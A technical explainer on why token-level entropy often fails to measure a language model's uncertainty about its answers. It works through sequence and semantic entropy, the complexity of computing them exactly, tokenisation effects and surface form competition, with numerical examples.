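# Why token-level entropy often fails to measure a language model's uncertainty about its answers

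## How a language model assigns probability to an answer

Uncertainty quantification for language models means measuring how unsure a model is about an answer, so that people and programs can tell which answers to trust and which to check. A language model writes an answer one token, or small piece of text, at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Entropy, a standard measure from information theory, condenses these probabilities into one number. Entropy works well for a single step, but measuring uncertainty over a whole answer is much harder, and a good deal of research has gone into what to compute instead.

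### A classifier with ten labels

An ordinary classifier doesn't have these problems. For example, a classifier that reads handwritten digits takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9, which add up to 1. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) compares a language model to this kind of system, because at each step a language model also turns an input into probabilities over a fixed set of labels.

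The entropy of a classifier with C labels takes one line, which Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, write as

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where the sum runs over the C labels and p(c) is the probability of label c. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log C, when every label is equally likely.

With two labels at probability 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.33 nats. With ten equally likely digits, the entropy is 2.30 nats. If one digit has probability 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.50 nats, which is less than that of a fair coin toss even though all ten digits are still possible.

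The unit of entropy depends on the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits, with 1 nat equal to about 1.44 bits, so the coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats or exactly 1 bit. Papers often leave the unit out, which makes the figure ambiguous. For example, *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) lists an entropy of 0.94 for three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. This is in nats, and equals 1.36 bits.

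### Tokens and the product formula

In a language model the labels are tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens a model can produce. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary, starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text, replaces it with a new symbol, and repeats. Baptista and colleagues run the procedure on the string "abcababc". The most frequent pair is "ab", which becomes "d" and leaves "dcddc". Then "dc" becomes "e", which leaves "ede". The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, and the vocabulary has gained two entries. On ordinary text, most common words end up as one token each, while rarer words remain in pieces.

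Baptista and colleagues put the typical vocabulary size in the tens of thousands of tokens, and Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, give 199,997 for a tokeniser from OpenAI. One entry in the vocabulary is a stop token, which marks the end of the answer.

The size of the list is not the main change from the digit reader, though. A digit reader makes one choice and is done. A language model makes a choice, adds the chosen token to the text so far, and then computes a fresh list of probabilities that depends on everything before it. A complete answer, or sequence, is a string of such choices ending in the stop token, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the way:

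p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × p(stop | prompt, all earlier tokens).

This involves no approximation. Any probability distribution over strings factors in this way, and the model supplies every factor.

Suppose a model is asked who designed a certain bridge, and it assigns nonzero probability to only four answers. Each answer consists of a one-token first name, a one-token surname and the stop token, which has probability 1 after the surname.

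| Complete answer | First name | Surname, given the first name | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Anna Holm | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Peter Lund | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Peter Dahl | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

### Greedy decoding, sampling and temperature

A model's answer depends on the decoding method as well as the probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. In the bridge example, it picks "Anna" and then "Berg", an answer with probability 0.33. The most likely complete answer is "Peter Lund", at 0.36, but choosing "Anna" first rules it out. Baptista and colleagues note more generally that a less likely early token can lead to a more likely answer overall, and that greedy decoding never revisits an earlier choice.

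The literature tends to conflate maximum sequence probability with G-NLL. The maximum sequence probability is the probability of the most likely complete answer, 0.36. G-NLL is an uncertainty score equal to the negative log-probability of the greedily decoded answer, −ln 0.33, or 1.11 nats, so it is higher when the greedy answer is less probable. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, use the name "Maximum Sequence Probability" for a score that they compute on the greedy answer when the model generates freely. This report calls that score G-NLL.

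Sampling picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Repeating this until the answer is complete gives an exact sample from the distribution over complete answers, so "Peter Lund" would appear about 36 times in a hundred samples. A model's distribution over answers is therefore easy to sample from even when nobody can write it out.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The model computes a raw score for each token, and the softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. Temperature divides the raw scores before the softmax is applied. Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two tokens. If there are only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and the entropy drops from 0.33 nats to 0.07 nats. Doubling the temperature instead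 gives odds of 3 to 1 and an entropy of 0.56 nats. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Herbold and Lemmerich observe that choosing a temperature amounts to choosing a different language model, which seems right as far as entropy goes. An entropy describes a model at a particular temperature, so entropies measured at different temperatures are not comparable.

### Token entropy and sequence entropy

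The phrase "exact entropy" can refer to either of two quantities, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token at one position. The formula is the same as for the classifier, with the vocabulary in place of the ten digits. For a vocabulary of 199,997 tokens, the sum has 199,997 terms and can reach at most 12.2 nats. It is quick to compute because the model already calculates every token's probability in order to generate the next one. The result is the exact entropy of the model's distribution, but it doesn't measure whether that distribution reflects the facts.

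Calculating token-level entropy exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The software package *UQLM* (2025), which collects uncertainty scores for practical use, can compute entropy-based scores only when a model's interface exposes token probabilities. It includes variants that use just the K most likely tokens.

Token entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens, which the chosen token's probability does not show. Suppose the chosen token has probability 0.5, so its negative log-probability is 0.69 nats. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the token entropy is also 0.69 nats. If a thousand other tokens share it equally, the token entropy is 4.15 nats.

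The simplest way to get one figure for an answer is mean token entropy, which is the token entropy averaged over the positions of one generated answer. For "Anna Berg", the token entropies are 0.67 nats for the first name, 0.69 nats for the surname and 0 nats for the stop token, so the mean is 0.45 nats. The mean still takes little compute and is exact, but it describes only the steps that led to "Anna Berg".

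Sequence entropy, or predictive entropy, is the entropy of the model's distribution over all complete answers to a prompt. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines it over every finite string of tokens that ends in the stop token. The formula has the same form as before, with one term for each possible answer instead of one for each label. The bridge example has only four terms, which sum to 1.22 nats, or 1.75 bits.

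Summing the token entropies along one answer, without averaging, gives 1.36 nats for "Anna Berg" and 1.00 nats for "Peter Lund". The model starts with "Anna" 60% of the time and with "Peter" 40% of the time, so the expected sum is 0.6 × 1.36 + 0.4 × 1.00 = 1.22 nats, which is the sequence entropy. Huang and colleagues prove that whenever the sequence entropy is finite, it equals the average sum of token entropies over randomly sampled answers. The sum along a single sampled answer is only an estimate of the sequence entropy, and the result does not cover greedily decoded answers.

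Herbold and Lemmerich make the same distinction by treating each possible answer as a path through a tree that forks at each token. One can measure the entropy of a single fork, of all the forks along one path, or of the whole tree. In their example, a model begins its reply with "foo" or "bar", each with probability 0.49. A path that starts with "foo" never reaches the forks that follow "bar", so the entropy summed along that path leaves out their entropy.

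Even careful researchers can miss this distinction. Agnimo and colleagues describe mean token entropy as equal to the chain-rule expansion of sequence entropy, the identity that Huang and colleagues use in their proof. But the score, as Agnimo and colleagues define it, is computed along a single answer and divided by that answer's length, and either step alone is enough to break the equality. In the bridge example, the greedy answer has a mean token entropy of 0.45 nats, while the sequence entropy is 1.22 nats. Mean token entropy may still be a useful score, but it doesn't measure how widely the model's answers spread.

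### What an uncertainty score is for

People want an uncertainty score so they can act on it. When the score is high, a system can withhold the answer, send it for another check, or look up documents and try again. Gillis and Trappenberg describe withholding answers as trading coverage for accuracy, because the more answers a system withholds, the more accurate the remaining ones should be.

Suppose a model answers four questions. The two right answers have uncertainty scores of 0.2 and 0.9 nats, and the two wrong ones have scores of 0.6 and 1.5 nats. A system that withholds answers scoring above 1.0 nats gives three answers, two of them right. Lowering the limit to 0.5 nats leaves one answer, which is right.

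Uncertainty scores are usually graded by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on any particular cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the wrong answers score 1.5 and 0.6 nats and the right ones score 0.9 and 0.2 nats, which makes four pairs of a wrong answer and a right one. The wrong answer scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.9, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

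AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so converting them all from nats to bits, or making any other change that keeps the order, doesn't affect it. A score can therefore be a poor estimate of sequence entropy and still have a high AUROC. Even a perfectly measured entropy does little to reveal an error if the model gives nearly all its probability to a wrong answer. How well a score measures the model's distribution and how well it picks out errors are separate questions. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 scores on three small open-weight models and four hallucination benchmarks. Hallucinations here are answers without support in the supplied text or in what the model should have learned. They found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak.

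### Why the classifier formula does not carry over

The bridge example was easy because it had only four answers. A real model chooses from its whole vocabulary at every step, so the number of possible answers multiplies with each token. Sequence entropy has a term for each answer, and Herbold and Lemmerich warn that computing it exactly may take too much computation to be practical. Researchers mostly use a handful of sampled answers instead, which *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025) describes as "only a glimpse" of the distribution. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, and many scores compensate by dividing by the number of tokens, which is called length normalisation.

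Even if the sum were easy to compute, entropy over sequences would still treat different wordings of the same answer as different outcomes. The digit reader's labels exclude one another, since a 3 is not also a 7, but "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different sequences that give the same answer to a question about the capital of France. A meaning class is a set of answers that have the same meaning in the context of the question. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which is the entropy over these classes instead of over sequences.

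## Mathematical limits on what can be computed exactly

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ strings of ten tokens and 10¹⁰² strings of twenty. Malinin and Gales pointed out in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) that each string's term in the sequence entropy requires a separate pass through the model. At a billion strings a second, scoring every ten-token string would take more than 10³⁴ years.

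Entropy can still be computed exactly in some cases where there are too many possible outcomes to list. A hundred fair coin tosses have about 10³⁰ possible results, but their entropy is exactly 100 bits because each toss adds 1 bit. An exact calculation can be possible even with infinitely many answers. For example, suppose a toy model stops with probability 1/2 at every step, and otherwise writes "a" or "b" with probability 1/4 each. The token entropy is 1.5 bits at every step, and half the time the model continues with the same probabilities. The sequence entropy H therefore satisfies H = 1.5 + H/2, so H is 3 bits.

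This shortcut works because the toy model's next step doesn't depend on what it has already written. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, note that exact calculation is also possible for finite-state automata and context-free grammars. In these older models, many prefixes lead to the same situation, so an algorithm can solve each situation once. In a modern language model, the next-token probabilities can depend on the entire prefix, so this saving isn't generally available. For KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two models' distributions are, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that efficient exact algorithms exist for some automata, but they don't expect one for transformers, the networks behind current language models.

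### The probability of one answer

The probability of a single given answer is easy to compute because it doesn't require evaluating the other 10⁵¹ strings. A transformer can process the answer in one pass, which yields every factor in the product formula, and the logs of those factors add up to the answer's log-probability.

The probabilities of all of a language model's finished answers add up to 1, as long as the probability that an answer is still unfinished shrinks to zero as more tokens are generated. Kuhn and colleagues are mistaken when they write that "we lack a normalized probability density function over sentences", and the product formula in their own paper shows why. At every step the next-token probabilities add up to 1, so extending a prefix only divides its probability among the longer strings that begin with it. The finished answers and the unfinished prefixes together therefore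 always have probability 1, and any probability the unfinished prefixes lose goes to the finished answers. *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning* (2019) also concludes from the normalisation of each step that the distribution over finished answers is normalised.

The condition about unfinished prefixes can fail. If a model stops with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, half of its answers never end. A cap on answer length prevents this, as does any fixed positive minimum on the stop token's probability.

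Some models have no usable normalised distribution. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network whose probabilities can't be calculated without an intractable normalising constant. With a language model, we can calculate the exact probability of each sampled answer, but we have no way to sum over all possible sentences, so Kuhn and colleagues are right that the entropy has to be estimated by sampling.

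### The entropy chain rule

Token entropies are the correct ingredients of sequence entropy, and the derivation is short. Taking logs turns the product formula into a sum over positions:

−log p(answer) = Σ −log p(token t | prompt, earlier tokens).

Sequence entropy is the average of the left-hand side over sampled answers. On the right-hand side, take one position and hold the earlier tokens fixed. Averaging −log p over the possible next tokens, each weighted by its own probability, gives exactly the token entropy after that prefix. Averaging again over the prefixes and adding up the positions gives the chain rule:

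H(answer) = Σ E[H(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)],

where E is the average over prefixes that the model itself samples, and positions after the stop token contribute nothing.

That average is impractical to compute exactly because there can be about 10⁵¹ prefixes at the eleventh position, each with its own token entropy. The chain-rule estimate replaces the full average with an average over randomly generated answers, where each answer contributes the sum of its exact token entropies. These sums include uncertainty about wording as well as uncertainty about the answer itself.

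Dividing each answer's total by its number of tokens before averaging makes the chain-rule estimate and the plain average of −log p disagree if answers vary in length, even with many samples. Malinin and Gales state that both estimates become exact with enough samples, which is true of the totals, but their formulas include this division. Suppose a model always writes "Anna", then either stops (probability 0.9) or adds "Berg" and stops (probability 0.1). The sequence entropy is 0.33 nats. If the length includes the stop token, the divided plain average tends to 0.12 nats per token and the divided chain-rule estimate tends to 0.16.

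Whether token entropies are added or averaged can matter a lot. Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, compared the sum of token entropies with the mean per step. On MATH500, which contains competition mathematics problems, the sum had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.87 across four models, while the mean had 0.39 to 0.71. On the easier GSM8K problems, the mean did better than the sum for two of the four models. The sum isn't quite the sequence entropy, because the answers were sampled from a sharpened version of each model's distribution. Length alone also predicted errors well on MATH500, so some of the sum's advantage there may reflect longer answers.

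### Why exact entropy is hard

No rearrangement of the sum is likely to give an efficient way to compute exact sequence entropy for every model, because such a method would also solve a counting problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution.

Boolean formulas combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether any assignment of values makes a formula true. SAT is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Counting the satisfying assignments is #P-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for counting problems. Counting is at least as hard as SAT, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when the count is above zero.

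Suppose a model assigns values to the n variables of a formula by writing n random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. If the bits satisfy the formula, the model writes one more random bit; otherwise, it writes 0. Then it stops. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, because it is easy to check whether a given assignment satisfies a formula.

By the chain rule, the first n positions contribute n bits of entropy. The last bit has a token entropy of 1 bit after a satisfying assignment and 0 after any other, so on average it contributes the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula:

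H = n + (number of satisfying assignments) / 2ⁿ bits.

For example, the formula "a or (b and c)" is true for 5 of its 8 assignments, so the entropy is 3.625 bits. Subtracting 3 and multiplying by 8 recovers the count of 5, so any method that computes the entropy exactly can also count the assignments that make a formula true.

The proof still holds even though a softmax never outputs a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If the fixed bit has probability 0.999 instead of 1, its entropy is 0.011 bits, and one can correct for this known amount and solve for the fraction.

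*Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* (2022) contains a related argument about the uniform distribution over a formula's solutions. The entropy of this distribution is the log of the number of solutions. Sampling from it can itself be hard, because it requires finding solutions. The model with the extra bit is easy to sample from, like a real language model, but its exact entropy is still hard to compute.

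The proof covers worst cases and exact values, so it doesn't rule out useful estimates. The fraction of satisfying assignments in the example is easy to approximate. If we draw 10,000 random assignments and count how many satisfy the formula, the standard error is at most 0.005, however many variables there are. With 100 variables, the entropy must lie between 100 and 101 bits even without sampling, and sampling narrows this to about a hundredth of a bit. Only the later digits are hard to compute. One extra satisfying assignment changes the entropy by about 10⁻³⁰ bits, which is too small to matter for an uncertainty score.

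The same reasoning applies to ordinary answers of limited length. If an answer has at most 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, its token entropies sum to between 0 and 235 nats. Because this sum is bounded, its average converges as more answers are sampled. Some entropies can also be computed exactly, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. *Scalable Precise Computation of Shannon Entropy* (2025), for example, introduces a tool that computes exact entropies for formulas describing circuits by counting solutions.

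### The most likely answer

Maximum sequence probability is the main alternative to entropy as a measure of uncertainty over whole answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) derives both from scoring rules, which penalize a probabilistic prediction based on the outcome, in this case an answer sampled from the model. If the penalty is the negative log of the answer's probability, the expected penalty is the sequence entropy. If the penalty is 0 for the model's most likely answer and 1 for any other, the expected penalty is 1 minus the maximum sequence probability.

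In the bridge example the maximum probability is 0.36, so the expected penalty is 0.64. Spreading the remaining 0.64 over three million answers instead of three would leave the penalty unchanged but make the entropy much larger. The negative log of the maximum probability, here 1.02 nats, can never exceed the sequence entropy, here 1.22 nats, because entropy is an average of negative log-probabilities and the most likely answer has the smallest one.

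Computing this quantity requires a search rather than a sum. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that the search is NP-hard. The proof also starts from a model that writes random bits and checks a formula. One can get much the same result by swapping the two cases in the entropy proof, so that the model writes a fixed bit after a satisfying assignment and a random bit after any other.

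| First three bits | Strings in the entropy proof | Strings after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy "a or (b and c)" (5 of 8) | 10 strings, probability 1/16 each | 5 strings, probability 1/8 each |
| Don't satisfy it (3 of 8) | 3 strings, probability 1/8 each | 6 strings, probability 1/16 each |

After the swap, the strings that satisfying assignments lead to are twice as likely as any others. If the first bits of the most likely string don't satisfy the formula, no assignment does, so finding that string settles whether the formula can be satisfied. Pachet and Roy show that deciding whether any string of a given length reaches a given probability is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a correct "yes" is quick to verify by checking a proposed string.

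The negative log-probability of the most likely string can be hard to approximate even roughly, unlike entropy. Suppose the model writes n random bits, instead of one, after an assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula. The negative log-probability of the most likely string is then n bits if the formula has a solution and 2n bits if it doesn't. An estimate that was off by 40% of n would still show whether the formula has a solution.

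But every string in these examples is extremely unlikely, while short factual answers often have much higher probabilities. If an answer has probability 0.1, then 50 samples will include it 99.5% of the time. We can sometimes even prove that an answer is the most likely one. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, a thesis about earlier language models, observes that any string with a probability above 0.5 must be the most likely. More generally, the most likely answer found so far is the most likely overall if the remaining probability is smaller than its own. In the bridge example, once "Peter Lund" (0.36) and "Anna Berg" (0.33) have been sampled, only 0.31 remains, so no unseen answer can be more likely than "Peter Lund".

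Greedy decoding is the usual shortcut for finding the most likely answer. It may miss that answer, so G-NLL, the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer, can be higher than the negative log of the maximum sequence probability but never lower. Aichberger and colleagues still found in their tests that G-NLL matched or beat scores that take more computation.

A better search doesn't necessarily find a better answer, either. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) recounts a 2019 experiment by Stahlberg and Byrne in which exact search on machine translation models often returned the empty string as the most likely output. Exact search was evidently feasible for those models, despite the worst-case proof.

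### The total probability of a meaning class

Computing semantic entropy requires the probability of each meaning class, which Kuhn and colleagues define as the sum of the probabilities of all its members. The class containing "Paris" also includes every longer sentence that gives the same answer.

Such a sum can be hard because of the class, the model or both. To see how the class can make it hard, suppose a model writes n random bits and stops. Its sequence entropy is exactly n bits. But if one class contains all the strings that satisfy some formula, its probability is the fraction of strings that satisfy the formula, and computing that exactly means counting solutions. When the difficulty comes from the model, the class can be very simple. Pachet and Roy prove that computing the total probability of all answers of a given length is #P-hard, even though membership in that class can be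 checked by counting tokens. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) separates the same two sources of difficulty. One of its examples is the probability that a sequence ends in "love", which requires a sum over all the sequences that end that way.

It is still easy to sample a class by generating an answer and checking which class it belongs to. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) observes that, for any rule that maps a model's strings to new outputs, sampling an output is efficient, but summing the probabilities of all the strings that map to it is generally infeasible. Sampling therefore gives the probability of the generated answer but not of its class.

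Gheorghiu and Hoban (2020), in *Estimating the entropy of shallow circuit outputs is hard*, consider circuits that map random input bits to output bits, where many inputs may give the same output. They give evidence that deciding which of two such circuits has the higher output entropy is hard, even when the circuits are shallow, by linking it to Learning With Errors, a problem that some modern cryptography relies on being hard. If a language model writes random bits, and two answers count as having the same meaning when a circuit maps them to the same output, then the model's semantic entropy equals the circuit's output entropy. So in the worst case semantic entropy can be hard even to approximate, unlike sequence entropy for answers of limited length.

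Such a case requires a vast number of classes, with members that nobody could match up from a reasonable sample. Ordinary questions are very different. Kuhn and colleagues found that their sampled answers usually fell into only a few classes. With so few, the share of samples in each class is a sensible estimate of its probability, and discrete semantic entropy uses these shares.

### Several tokenisations of one text

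Strictly speaking, even the probability of a single text is a sum over all the token strings that produce it. A vocabulary usually contains short pieces as well as long ones, so different token strings can produce the same characters. The tokeniser picks one standard split, but the model gives some probability to the others too. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calculates that its own abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenisations with the vocabulary of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2.

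Finding the most likely tokenisation of a text is NP-hard, and computing the text's total probability over all tokenisations is #P-hard. The proof encodes a logical formula as a string. The string repeats "abc" once for each variable, and the vocabulary allows only two ways to split each copy, "a" + "bc" for true and "ab" + "c" for false. Then comes one "d" for each condition in the formula, and the model gives that "d" a high probability only if the earlier splits meet the condition. The most likely tokenisation therefore shows whether the formula has a solution, and the total probability shows how many solutions it has.

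Exact computation can be possible even when a text has exponentially many tokenisations. In *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell (2021) compute the exact entropy of a tokeniser's distribution over the ways to split a text. Their tokeniser scores each piece without regard to its neighbours, so an algorithm can move along the text once and reuse its results at each character. A language model's score for a piece depends on all the earlier pieces, so they had to estimate the model's total probability for the text, over all its tokenisations, from samples.

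Cao and Rimell sampled 128 tokenisations for each document and measured perplexity, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Counting the alternative tokenisations lowered perplexity by at most 0.3% on news text similar to the training data, and by up to 1.9% on abstracts of scientific papers. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) found that ignoring the alternatives changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, with larger gaps for text full of long, complex words.

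Geh and colleagues also found that the standard tokenisation usually has nearly all of a text's probability. For example, it dominates the 52 possible tokenisations of the word "Tokens" under Llama 2. They could not compute the exact total for longer texts, but none of their estimates was meaningfully higher than the standard tokenisation's probability. So although computing the exact sum is #P-hard, the standard tokenisation's probability is very close to it for most English text.

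A model sometimes gives a non-standard split of a string a higher probability than the tokeniser's standard split. Google's Gemma model splits " tongueless" into "tongue" and "less" with probability 0.518, and into the standard three pieces with probability 0.474. For the rare string "Hypnopaturist", the standard split has probability 0.0004 and another split has probability 0.9948. Non-standard splits became more common as generated text got longer, mostly in code and in languages other than English.

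*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) gives an exact method for a slightly different problem. The method computes the probability that a text begins with a given string of bytes, excluding token sequences that the tokeniser would never produce.

Tokenisation adds a little entropy unrelated to the answer. By the chain rule, the entropy over token strings equals the entropy over texts plus the average entropy of how each text is split into tokens. If Gemma were certain that the next word was "tongueless", the choice between splits would still add about 0.7 nats, as much as a coin toss between two different answers.

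## Mathematical analysis of many wordings for one meaning

Just as the entropy over token strings splits into an entropy over texts and an entropy over ways of cutting them up, the entropy over texts splits into a part for what the model means and a part for how it puts it:

H(answer) = H(meaning) + H(wording given meaning).

To derive this, take an answer s in meaning class c. Its probability is p(s) = p(c) × p(s | c), where p(s | c) is the answer's share of its class's probability. Taking negative logs gives

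−log p(s) = −log p(c) − log p(s | c).

When both sides are averaged over the model's answers, the left side becomes sequence entropy and the first term on the right becomes semantic entropy. The last term becomes wording entropy, which is the average entropy within a class, weighted by how often the model's answers fall in each class.

The derivation assumes only that every answer belongs to exactly one class. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) describes grouping by meaning as a coarsening of the distribution over complete answers. Coarsening a distribution can lower its entropy but never raise it, so semantic entropy can't exceed sequence entropy. The two are equal only when the model has a single wording for each meaning. This inequality holds for exact entropies, but estimates from a few samples can violate it, especially if one of them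 is divided by length.

Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which a model names the capital of France. It answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.943 nats. Merging the first two leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.325 nats. The other 0.618 nats, about two-thirds of the total, come from the choice of wording and not from uncertainty about the city. This share can also be calculated directly. Within the Paris class, the two wordings have probabilities of 5/9 and 4/9, with an entropy of 0.687 nats, and multiplying that by the class's probability of 0.9 gives 0.618 nats.

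### When wording entropy does harm

Wording entropy makes sequence entropy a worse uncertainty score only if it varies between questions. If every question had the same 0.62 nats of wording entropy, sequence entropy would equal semantic entropy plus a constant, so both would rank the questions in the same order and have the same AUROC.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly with a semantic entropy of 0.1 nats and another incorrectly with a semantic entropy of 1.0 nats. Sequence entropy, which also includes wording entropy, ranks the correct answer as more uncertain only if its wording entropy is more than 0.9 nats higher than the wrong answer's. For example, wording entropies of 2.0 nats for the correct answer and 0.2 nats for the wrong one give totals of 2.1 and 1.2 nats.

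Variation in wording that is unrelated to correctness acts as noise. As a rough model, let semantic entropy follow a bell curve for right answers and the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation for wrong ones. Its AUROC is then 0.76. Adding independent wording entropy with the same spread lowers the AUROC to 0.69, and doubling the spread of the wording entropy lowers it to 0.62. Whether wording entropy is unrelated to correctness has to be tested empirically. If a language model varies its phrasing more when it is wrong, wording entropy helps identify wrong answers, and sequence entropy could beat semantic entropy.

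Variation in wording is most likely to distort token-level entropy when models answer in free sentences. If a sentence has ten places where the model is equally likely to use either of two synonyms, those choices add 6.9 nats, as much as uncertainty among 1,024 equally likely answers with different meanings. The distortion is worse when some questions call for a sentence and others for a name, because the score then partly reflects the type of question. One-word answers leave little room for different wordings, and multiple-choice answers given as a letter leave almost none, so sequence entropy and semantic entropy are nearly equal in these cases.

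Small variations are possible even in these short formats. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) calculates a model's rating from the probabilities of the permitted options, adding the probabilities of each option with and without a leading space. An option whose two versions each have probability 0.25 therefore totals 0.50 and beats an option with a single version at 0.40, although greedy decoding would output the single version.

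### Surface form competition

Split probability can thus change which answer ranks first, as well as how uncertain the model looks. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, which studies multiple-choice tests where the model picks the listed option with the highest probability as a string. In one question, a human wants to submerge himself in water, and the options for what he should use are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may well put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which means much the same as the right option, "Whirlpool bath", but isn't on the list. That leaves less probability for "Whirlpool bath", which can then lose to "Puddle".

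*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) has a smaller example, in which a model asked "Who barks?" gives "dog" 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4. The most likely word is "cat", even though the model puts 0.6 on the right animal. This also affects G-NLL, which scores the greedy answer, "cat", at 0.92 nats. The most likely meaning, dog, would score 0.51 nats if one could add up the probabilities of its wordings.

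Holtzman and colleagues' correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "? the answer is:". A rare phrase like "Whirlpool bath" has a low probability in any context, so the division compensates for its rarity. They tested the correction on 16 test sets with eight models from OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Depending on the model, it gave the best or joint best accuracy on 63% to 87% of the test sets. For the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA rose from 33.2% to 58.0%.

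It is less clear whether the gain comes from removing competition between synonyms. Holtzman and colleagues tested this with COPA, where the model chooses between two causes or two effects. After "The bar closed because", the continuation "it was 3 AM" has a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so an equally good answer is about 55 times less likely. They then reversed the sentences so that the model scored the same words, "the bar closed", after each possible cause. The log-probability of those words was about −12 after either version of the time. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason plain probability does badly. Their accuracy figures are weaker evidence for this, because reversing the sentences raised the accuracy of plain probability for four of the eight models, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three, including the largest,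 which went from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences also read less naturally, which may hide some of the benefit.

The correction can also lower accuracy. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, the largest model scored 53.5% with the correction and 77.2% with the average log-probability per token.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) gives a way to bound how much probability an answer choice loses to its synonyms without listing the synonyms. Unlisted wordings can have at most the probability left over from the listed options, so they can't change the answer if that leftover is smaller than the top option's lead. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle"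 would be 0.45, still below 0.55.

They applied this bound to six models, the newest from 2022. Once the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the predictions of the instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions). But putting more probability on the listed options didn't reliably make models more accurate. Across prompts for MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the rank correlation between probability on the listed options and accuracy was 1.00 for Google's FLAN-T5 and −0.84 for two models trained only to predict text. Holtzman and colleagues' correction generally lowered accuracy for the strongest models. So synonyms split probability, but that probably isn't the main reason models miss multiple-choice questions, and listing the options removes most of the effect.

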